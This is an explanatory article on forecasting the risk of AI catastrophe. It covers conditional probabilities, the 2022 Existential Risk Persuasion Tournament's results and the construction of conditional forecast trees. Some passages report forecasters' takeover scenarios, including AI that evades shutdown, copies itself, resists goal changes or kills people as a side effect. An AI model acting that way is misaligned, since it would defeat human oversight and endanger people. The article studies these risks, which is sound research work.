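# Forecasting AI catastrophe under technical and institutional conditions: surveys, tournaments and conditional trees

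## What a conditional forecast of AI catastrophe is

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of the probability that AI will kill a large part or all of humanity, or leave people permanently unable to steer their own future. Surveys have collected such estimates since the early 2010s, and people informally call the number "p(doom)". A conditional forecast estimates the probability of the same outcome, assuming that something else is true, for instance that a certain safety problem turns out to be hard or that the major powers sign a treaty on AI.

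U stands for the ultimate question, which is about the far-off outcome a study is meant to forecast, usually human extinction caused by AI before 2100. P(U) is the overall probability of that outcome. P(U|c), read as "the probability of U given c", is its probability supposing that event c has occurred. If c is an earlier event that people will be able to check, the question of whether it occurs is called an indicator question.

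### What a single number hides

People worry about AI for two different reasons. Some expect a catastrophe because they think alignment, the task of making an AI system do what its developers intend, is very hard for highly capable systems. Others worry more about the institutions in charge, such as companies that rush and governments that react late. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised both worries in a reply to Yann LeCun, then at Meta. He asked whether anyone can build a "supersmart" system that does not dominate people, and whether Meta or any other big company would choose a safer system over a more profitable one.

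A technical condition is a supposition about how hard alignment is or about progress on it, and an institutional condition is one about how well governments, companies and international bodies respond to AI risk.

Two people can give the same P(U) but disagree about what the risk depends on, and P(U) alone does not show the disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben both put P(U) at 10%. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. She puts the risk at 18% if it is and 2% if it is not, and she doubts that governments will make any difference. Ben has the same three numbers, but his depend on whether institutions are weak, and he doubts that the engineering matters much. If researchers showed convincingly that alignment is easy, Anna would drop to 2% and Ben would stay at 10%. If a strict and working international regime appeared instead, Ben would drop and Anna would stay at 10%. They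 would presumably also want to spend money on different things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, also objected to using a single probability of doom, in a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He wrote that people with the same numbers may have "wildly different models", and that the number we want is "action-conditional doom", the risk given that somebody takes a particular action. The post suggests factoring the probability into how hard superintelligence is to navigate and how competently humanity will navigate it, which is close to the split between technical and institutional conditions. One commenter called it crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover, but added that the numbers worth discussing are mostly conditional, such as the chance of a bad outcome given some facts about misalignment and some strategy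 for reducing the risk.

People can agree on the total risk of AI catastrophe while disagreeing about what is likely to prevent it. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive: a scientific barrier prevents very powerful AI; humanity bans the research; the systems arrive but have goals that leave people alone; or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each is given a probability of success, assuming the ones before it have failed, and the risk is the product of the four probabilities of failure. The paper's "alignment fan" gives the four routes 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Someone who swapped the second and third figures, giving 50% to a ban and 20% to alignment, would also arrive at 21.6%, but would put more hope in a ban than in alignment.

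Their method also shows a drawback of breaking the question up. An optimist who gives each route a 90% chance gets a risk of one in ten thousand, while a pessimist who gives each route 10% gets about 66%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each step and 6,561 at the end. A conditional breakdown therefore shows people's reasons but does not by itself bring their forecasts closer together, and small errors at each step can compound into a large one.

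### The arithmetic

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. She puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% if it is hard and at 5% if it is not. Her overall probability follows from the law of total probability, which weights each conditional forecast by the chance that its condition holds:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

= 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05

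= 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13

Her overall forecast should therefore be 13%. She can also use the law to check her forecasts, because an overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones and so must lie between them. If she had said 10% overall, 25% if alignment is hard and 12% if it is not, at least one of those numbers would be wrong.

Relative risk, P(U|c) / P(U), is how many times as likely the outcome becomes if the condition holds. Here it is 0.25 / 0.13, or about 1.9. If alignment turns out not to be hard, it is 0.05 / 0.13, or about 0.4.

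Epidemiologists usually define the term differently, dividing by the risk in the group without the condition, which would give 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Studies of AI risk that use conditional trees (diagrams linking indicator events to an ultimate outcome) divide by the overall forecast instead. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with made-up numbers about a vaccine. If you learn that a person has been vaccinated, your estimate of her chance of catching the disease halves. If you then learn that she has been near the virus, your estimate becomes 3.5 times as high.

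Relative risk can never exceed 1 / P(c), because P(c) × P(U|c) can never exceed P(U). A condition with a 40% chance of holding can raise the forecast by a factor of at most 2.5, while one with a 1% chance could in principle raise it by a factor of 100. Large multipliers therefore tend to come from conditions that the forecaster considers very unlikely.

A real example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting studies on long-term risks. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described it in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Forecasters sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%. They said they would raise this to about 1% if, by 2030, an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models can copy themselves,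 acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. That is a relative risk of ten. But they gave this finding only about a 1% chance. By the law of total probability, it accounts for 0.01 of their 0.1 percentage points, and if 2030 came without such a finding, their forecast should fall only to about 0.09%. The question therefore has little value of information for them (a measure of how far a forecaster expects the answer to shift her view), although the finding would alarm them.

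### Seeing, doing and asking backwards

The sceptics' answer describes how they would revise their estimate if they learned that an evaluator had found a model that can evade shutdown. They would revise it because the finding is evidence about what AI systems can do, not because the finding itself makes anyone less safe. A government that closed every evaluator would prevent such findings without lowering the risk.

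The probability of U if someone brings c about is a different quantity, which statisticians write as P(U|do(c)). The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy’s fundamental flaw*, an essay about prediction markets in which bets count only if some decision goes ahead. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer and smoke less, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Another post, *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, says that such markets estimate whether one thing happens in worlds where another does, not what would follow if you made the other thing happen.

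For AI, the difference can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose that a treaty limiting the training of powerful systems halves the risk of catastrophe wherever governments sign it, and that governments mostly sign when something has frightened them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Frightening world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in it | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |
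| Risk without the treaty | 40% | 4% |
| Risk with the treaty | 20% | 2% |

A forecaster who learns only that governments have signed the treaty should put the risk at about 10.5%, because a signature raises the chance of being in the frightening world from 10% to about 47%. If she learns that they have not signed, she should put it at about 4.9%. The treaty itself halves the risk, which would be 7.6% if somebody could prevent the treaty in both worlds and 3.8% if somebody could impose it in both. Both comparisons are correct, but the first includes what a signature indicates about which world she is in, while the second isolates the treaty's effect.

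The bias can also run the other way. A government that passes a good AI law may be competent in many other ways, and readers may then credit the law with the effects of that competence. The bias matters most for institutional conditions, because people choose whether to adopt treaties and laws, and readers of a forecast about them will want to know whether to do so. The difficulty of alignment, by contrast, may be a fact that nobody chooses, and it usually makes sense just to suppose that one finds it out.

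How serious the problem is for markets is still disputed. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, warned in 2013 that a decision can reveal information that only the decision-makers hold. In reply to Dynomight's essay, he argued that prices will settle on whichever version of the conditional wins bets, and that decisions should use that version. Dynomight answered that nobody has stated the assumptions under which that version would be the causal one. Surveys have no betting to settle which version is used, so their results depend on how respondents understood the question. McCaslin and colleagues say they did not restrict their trees to causal links or probe for causality in their interviews. It is therefore safest to read their numbers as forecasts of what is likely if an event is observed, not of what the event would cause. *About FRI* lists forecasts of a policy's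 effects as a separate kind of work.

Everyday talk about p(doom) also blurs this distinction. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that people usually mean the risk on the current trajectory, but don't make clear whether that trajectory includes what they will do about the risk.

Some surveys instead ask respondents to suppose that AI has already caused a catastrophe, and then to say how it happened, for example whether people misused a system on purpose or the system pursued goals of its own. The answers are probabilities given U, not probabilities of U. In the example with the 13%, catastrophe and hard alignment occur together with probability 0.10, so the chance that alignment was hard, given a catastrophe, is 0.10 / 0.13, or about 77%. The chance of catastrophe given that alignment is hard is only 25%, so readers who confuse the two will badly misjudge the danger.

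The 77% also doesn't measure the size of the risk. Dividing both of the forecaster's conditional estimates by ten would cut the overall risk from 13% to 1.3% but leave the 77% unchanged. Nor does the figure mean that hard alignment causes 77% of the risk. She thinks there is a 5% risk even if alignment is easy. If the same 5% risk is also present when alignment is hard, the difficulty of alignment accounts for only 8 of the 13 percentage points, or about 62%.

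### Whom the studies ask, and about what

The respondents come from a few overlapping groups. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over short horizons, usually up to two years. AI researchers build or study AI systems, and many have never worked on catastrophic risk. People who work on AI risk, in technical safety research or governance, know the arguments best, but many presumably chose the work because they already found those arguments convincing. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the write-up by Rose Hadshar and FRI.

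Estimates depend a good deal on who is surveyed. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. The post adds that people who thought the subject silly may not have responded, which would raise the averages.

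Later studies often chose people partly for their opinions, which makes the groups harder to compare. FRI recruited 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed, according to its post *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, 13 of whom put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and then, for balance, picked three superforecasters who put it below 10%. If the two groups answer a conditional question differently, the cause could be forecasting skill, professional training, or that one group was worried to begin with.

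Forecasts differ in the outcomes they cover as well as in who makes them. Extinction is the narrowest outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues define it as the world's population falling below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The 2022 tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, which could leave most of humanity alive. The choice of outcome can change how far apart two groups seem to be. Karger reports that, for all sources of risk together, the experts' estimate for extinction was six times the superforecasters', while their estimate for catastrophe was only about twice as high.

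Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and writers define it differently. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives, which other writers might well include. An existential catastrophe in their sense can happen without mass death. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not qualify if the survivors recovered.

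Time spans differ as well. Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind, while the forecasting studies mostly stop at 2100. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists further readings of the term, including death from AI within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. The last reading is already a conditional forecast because it assumes that superintelligence arrives, which many sceptics doubt will happen soon.

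## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's work on conditional forecasts grew partly out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked for hardly any. In the tournament, 169 people estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other threats would kill much or all of humanity, and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers did not ask how the risk would differ if alignment were easy or governments responded well, but participants wrote down their reasons at length, and many were about alignment and governments.

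### How the tournament worked

Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, applied for funding in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published estimates of the main risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and people often cited them although they were only one person's estimates. In the podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group thought about all these risks together. They also knew that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

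Hadshar's post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The two totals are probably swapped, which would mean that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. A commenter on the post, citing the full report, notes that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

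The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and Karger puts the total at more than five million words.

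All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also each received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI progress and spending on the largest AI training run, and could answer more of these if they wished. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from some bad effect of AI to human extinction.

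### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for being right, which isn't possible for forecasts about 2100. For every question that ran past 2030, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the others' actual forecasts, the higher the participant's score.

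Suppose one participant thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but correctly predicts that the typical superforecaster will say 0.4% and the typical AI expert 3%. She will score very well because the score depends on her predictions of other people, so she has no reason to hide her real opinion. A participant who says 0.4% himself and assumes that the experts roughly agree with him will score worse.

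The hope is that people who are good at predicting what others will conclude from the evidence are also good at judging it themselves. Hadshar reports some support for this on short-range questions, where reciprocal accuracy correlates with ordinary accuracy. It is unclear whether this extends to questions about 2100. If the whole crowd is wrong in the same direction, the person who best predicts the crowd still scores highest.

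The organisers also wanted participants to argue well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mentions bonus payments for those who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

### The AI forecasts

The tournament counted as extinction any outcome in which AI wiped out humanity or cut it to fewer than 5,000 people, and as a catastrophe the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median forecasts that Hadshar reports:

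| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their forecast for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. The 6% and 1% that readers may see quoted as the tournament's extinction forecasts are the medians for extinction from all causes, although Karger at one point in the interview gives them as the figures for AI.

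Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). Despite their low forecasts, superforecasters, like experts, gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

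People with high reciprocal scores were less worried than their colleagues. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that better forecasters give lower numbers, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests superforecasters had this advantage because they are a small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

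### Assuming that AGI arrives

A survey after the tournament asked conditional questions about extinction from AI, which the tournament itself had not included. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation caused by AI. A second version of the question assumed "transformative AI", which the survey defined only by economic growth, with world output in some year exceeding 115% of the highest output in any earlier year.

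The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of only the people who answered the survey, so it differs a little from the medians for all participants.

| | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
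| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

On the face of it, the arrival of AGI has a relative risk of about 4.4 in superforecasters' forecasts and 3 in AI experts' forecasts. Hadshar reports that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts conditional on AGI arriving.

This comparison is flawed because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for "the probability of human extinction" without mentioning a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% without any assumption about AGI, so anyone who took the survey question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI made any difference. Most respondents probably did have AI in mind, given what they had just been asked to assume, but nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the condition and how much from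 the wording.

The superforecasters' numbers are also hard to reconcile. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. If they thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, and extinction 1% likely in that case, their overall forecast should have been at least 0.5%, more than double what they gave. Perhaps they considered full substitution for human labour a much higher bar than the list of capabilities. Or perhaps no single forecaster held all these views, because each median can come from a different person.

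Even so, the survey suggests that the two groups' main disagreement was not about whether AGI would come. The AI experts' unconditional forecast was about nine times the superforecasters'. It was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, and three times as high when they instead assumed very fast economic growth.

### The technical reasons

Each team wrote a summary of the arguments its members had made, and Hadshar collects the main ones.

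Forecasters who gave low probabilities often doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period. They thought deep learning might have limits that more computing power and data would not overcome, and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had a long record of overestimating how fast the field would progress. One team added that hostile states, protesters and criminals would slow the field by attacking AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data.

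They also doubted that AI could kill everyone even if it were hostile. One team called this perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups, while the question counted only fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. An AI might want to eliminate anyone who could switch it off, but it would have little reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea. One team compared such villagers to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate.

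On alignment, the optimists said that AI systems would not necessarily be hostile to people, that safety research was growing, and that some AI systems could restrain others.

The worried forecasters answered that an AI would not have to hate people to kill them. A system trying to maximise some reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. It could also kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Such side effects avoid the objection about remote villages, since nobody would have to find the villagers. The worried side also argued that a system able to improve itself could invent weapons that no one has thought of, and that developers might get only a few attempts at aligning it.

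One team had a small piece of evidence that safety was falling behind. In an earlier forecasting contest, participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

### The institutional reasons

The low forecasters expected people to see the danger and act. Some thought governments would regulate AI if it became a risk, and one suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering the research in safer directions. Several thought no one would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because a faster decision would gain little and a misread sensor could be disastrous. One team wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Another argued that an AI that started taking over mines and chip factories would have to face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and others.

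The high forecasters had a much lower opinion of the same institutions. They expected people to hand over important systems for convenience and efficiency, and companies to put profit first. Militaries were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might overestimate how reliable AI would be. One team thought people would discount the threat because it was so strange, and that even those who believed in it would have more immediate worries. Others thought humans could not react fast enough if AI systems suddenly became much more capable.

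Some of these arguments are both technical and institutional. Whether armies could stop a hostile AI depends on how capable it is and how quickly governments notice it. People have more time to regulate if the technology improves gradually, so a forecaster who expects slow progress has a technical reason to be optimistic about institutions.

### Which reasons made the low forecasts low

FRI's accounts differ in emphasis. Hadshar treats two questions as central to the debate: whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. Karger, in the podcast interview, lists the pace of progress, alignment, and whether people would choose to deploy risky systems. He adds that people "really disagree" about regulation and about whether progress brings risk, more than about progress itself. Both accounts rely on summaries that researchers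 and their assistants made of a huge amount of text. No one asked the participants how many percentage points each argument contributed to their forecasts.

A rough check of the forecasts suggests that the difficulty of killing everyone explains little of the difference between the superforecasters and the AI experts. If it were the main reason for the superforecasters' low numbers, the two groups should have been much closer on catastrophe, which leaves up to nine tenths of humanity alive, than on extinction. They were only slightly closer. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 5.6 times their median for extinction, and the AI experts' was 4 times theirs. Both groups therefore seem to have thought it far harder to kill everyone than to kill a tenth of humanity.

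Doubts about the technology do not explain most of the disagreement either. The survey offers limited evidence for this, and the forecasts of AI capabilities also support it. AI experts expected an advanced system by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. For AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. These gaps are not trivial, but even the later dates leave decades before 2100 in which something could go wrong.

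The remaining questions are whether the systems would be misaligned, how much harm they could do, and whether people would stop them. The tournament's results cannot separate forecasters' views on these questions, but there are some hints that views about institutions mattered. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggests that superforecasters expected the world to adopt new capabilities gradually and under regulation, which would limit both growth and risk.

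The other hint is that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave high forecasts for AI risk also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear risks. A belief that governments handle danger badly is a reason to worry about all three, unlike a belief that alignment is hard, which is no reason to expect a nuclear war. Karger considers distrust of governments as an explanation, along with a more general belief that the world is fragile.

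Another possible explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters is that some people tend to give higher numbers, and the way a survey asks for very small probabilities can greatly change the answers. But the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural threats such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%.

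### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between the groups after months of argument, which the organisers had hoped would bring them together. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, finds the participants' continued disagreement puzzling if they were Bayesians, people who revise their probabilities consistently as evidence comes in. Two Bayesians who start from similar assumptions and share all their evidence should end up closer together. The paper finds the disagreement less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on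 questions where nobody would ever show them to be wrong. As support, it reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

The second finding suggests a bias, since the worried participants misjudged something they could have learned from the discussion. The first is weaker evidence, because an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. A bias among the worried participants also does not explain why the superforecasters did not change their forecasts.

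Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, wrote that the discussion was spread over 59 questions and had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. He would rather have argued about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and he could not get them to look at it closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with someone who did not see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, the man came to think the problem might be solvable.

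Others complained about effort. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, said he waited more than a week for feedback on his forecasts and had forgotten his reasoning by the time it came. Most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another commenter put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which means that many of the people best able to explain the technical arguments left before the end.

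These complaints are plausible, but better conditions might not have changed much. Karger says participants in FRI's later debate on AI alone spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged.

### The short-run forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

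| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On all four of these questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This counts in the experts' favour, but less than four separate successes would, because the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models affected all four results. Both groups thought the Olympiad result very unlikely.

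The experts did not keep this advantage on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them.

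Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat two very simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

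FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. These results don't support attributing either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones to greater skill.

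The missed forecasts of AI progress weaken the argument that progress would soon stall, on which many of the low risk forecasts partly relied, but they do not show whether advanced systems would be misaligned or whether governments would control them. Correcting the superforecasters' timelines alone would probably not raise their risk estimates to the experts' level, since they put extinction by 2100 at only 1% even when told to assume AGI by 2070. However, someone who now expects AGI by 2030 would need to reconsider the risk as well as the date, because institutions would have far less time to prepare.

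The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

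## How a conditional tree is built and scored

The 2022 tournament left it unclear how much each reason contributed to people's forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure this in another FRI study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and published the results in August 2024. They asked experts which earlier events would most change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. They then asked forecasters how much the answer to each question would change their own estimates.

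A conditional tree starts from a forecaster's current P(U). It splits at each indicator event into a yes branch and a no branch, and each path ends in a revised P(U).

### The interviews

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They wanted people who expected advanced AI soon and people who expected it late, with high and low estimates of the risk in both groups. But they found the experts through their funders and their own networks, and most of those experts were worried. Only one of the 21 put the risk of extinction below 1%.

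Interviewers spent up to ten minutes explaining conditional trees and then asked for P(U). They had instructions to refuse answers such as "if we do nothing, it's very probable", because these are already conditional forecasts.

The interviewee then suggested events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise P(U) a lot. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. They picked the best one, or combined several, and said what P(U) would become if it happened. The process was then repeated for later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. Interviewees who expected advanced AI soon thought these dates were too late, so the researchers began letting interviewees choose their own. When someone's P(U) was already very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it instead.

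Interviewees were offered $1,000 if one of the "highest value" questions came from their interview, but many still suggested dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers also didn't ask how likely each chosen event was, which they later regretted because scoring a question requires that probability.

### Writing and screening the questions

Most of the suggestions were too vague for anyone to judge later whether they had come true, so a team of question writers made them precise. For example, one expert had proposed the arrival of advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as defined by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about power-seeking AI. The finished question asks whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. The writers also adjusted thresholds when an event seemed almost certain or impossible.

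Small differences in wording can greatly change how informative an indicator question is. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had language models write indicator questions for events that people were betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market. One bet was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether they would both arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply when the police arrested two men, and hardly at all when charges followed four days later, so the first question was far more informative.

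The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully, so the researchers screened them first.

| Stage | Respondents | Questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 superforecasters | All 75 | About 1 minute |
| Main survey | 8 superforecasters | 13 | About 20 minutes |
| Main survey | 11 experts | A random 3 or 6 of the 13 | About 20 minutes |
| Follow-up survey | 7 of the superforecasters | 10 more | About 20 minutes |

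The main survey had 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from a forecasting website. The follow-up added eight more questions from the website and two interview questions that the researchers had dropped during screening.

Five people who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and knew the worried experts' views well stood in for those experts during the screening. For the 2030 questions, the ones the stand-ins ranked highly tended to score low with the experts. Each expert answered only a few questions, so each question was answered by four to six experts, and FRI warns against reading too much into any particular number.

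The superforecasters had all just taken part in a long debate with worried experts, and all of them still put the risk below 1%. Their average estimate was 0.25%, compared with 16.8% among the surveyed experts.

Respondents gave three numbers: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). The survey prompted them to revise their answers if P(c) × P(U|c) was larger than P(U). Many needed this prompt at first.

### Value of information

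To find a question's value of information (VOI), a forecaster works out how much a yes and a no would each change her forecast of U, then averages the two changes, weighting each by how likely she thinks that answer is.

To measure the size of a change, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. Suppose forecasters earn points according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The KL divergence is the number of points a forecaster should expect to lose by keeping her old forecast when the new one is right. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

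KL(new, old) = new × log₂(new / old) + (1 − new) × log₂((1 − new) / (1 − old))

and the unit is the bit. A move from 0.1% to 10% is worth about 0.53 bits, and a move from 40% to 50% only about 0.03, although both are changes of roughly ten percentage points. The value of information is then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

The forecaster doesn't have to supply P(U|not c), because it follows from her other three numbers by the law of total probability.

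Value of information (VOI) has a drawback when people start from very different forecasts. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will not cause extinction will have a tiny VOI for every question, including very good ones. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, who puts the risk at one in a million. If he is consistent, he can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

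They therefore divide VOI by the most that the forecaster could possibly learn, which is what she would learn if someone told her whether U will happen. This maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain she is now:

H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

POM VOI = VOI / H(U)

Entropy is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It is about 0.025 bits at the superforecasters' average of 0.25% and about 0.65 bits at the experts' average of 16.8%. Without dividing by entropy, the experts would seem to find nearly everything more informative just because they are less sure of the outcome. The researchers devised POM VOI after collecting the data, so nobody was writing questions to score well on it.

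### One forecaster's answer, worked through

In an unusual answer, one superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

If it does not happen, the risk falls by half:

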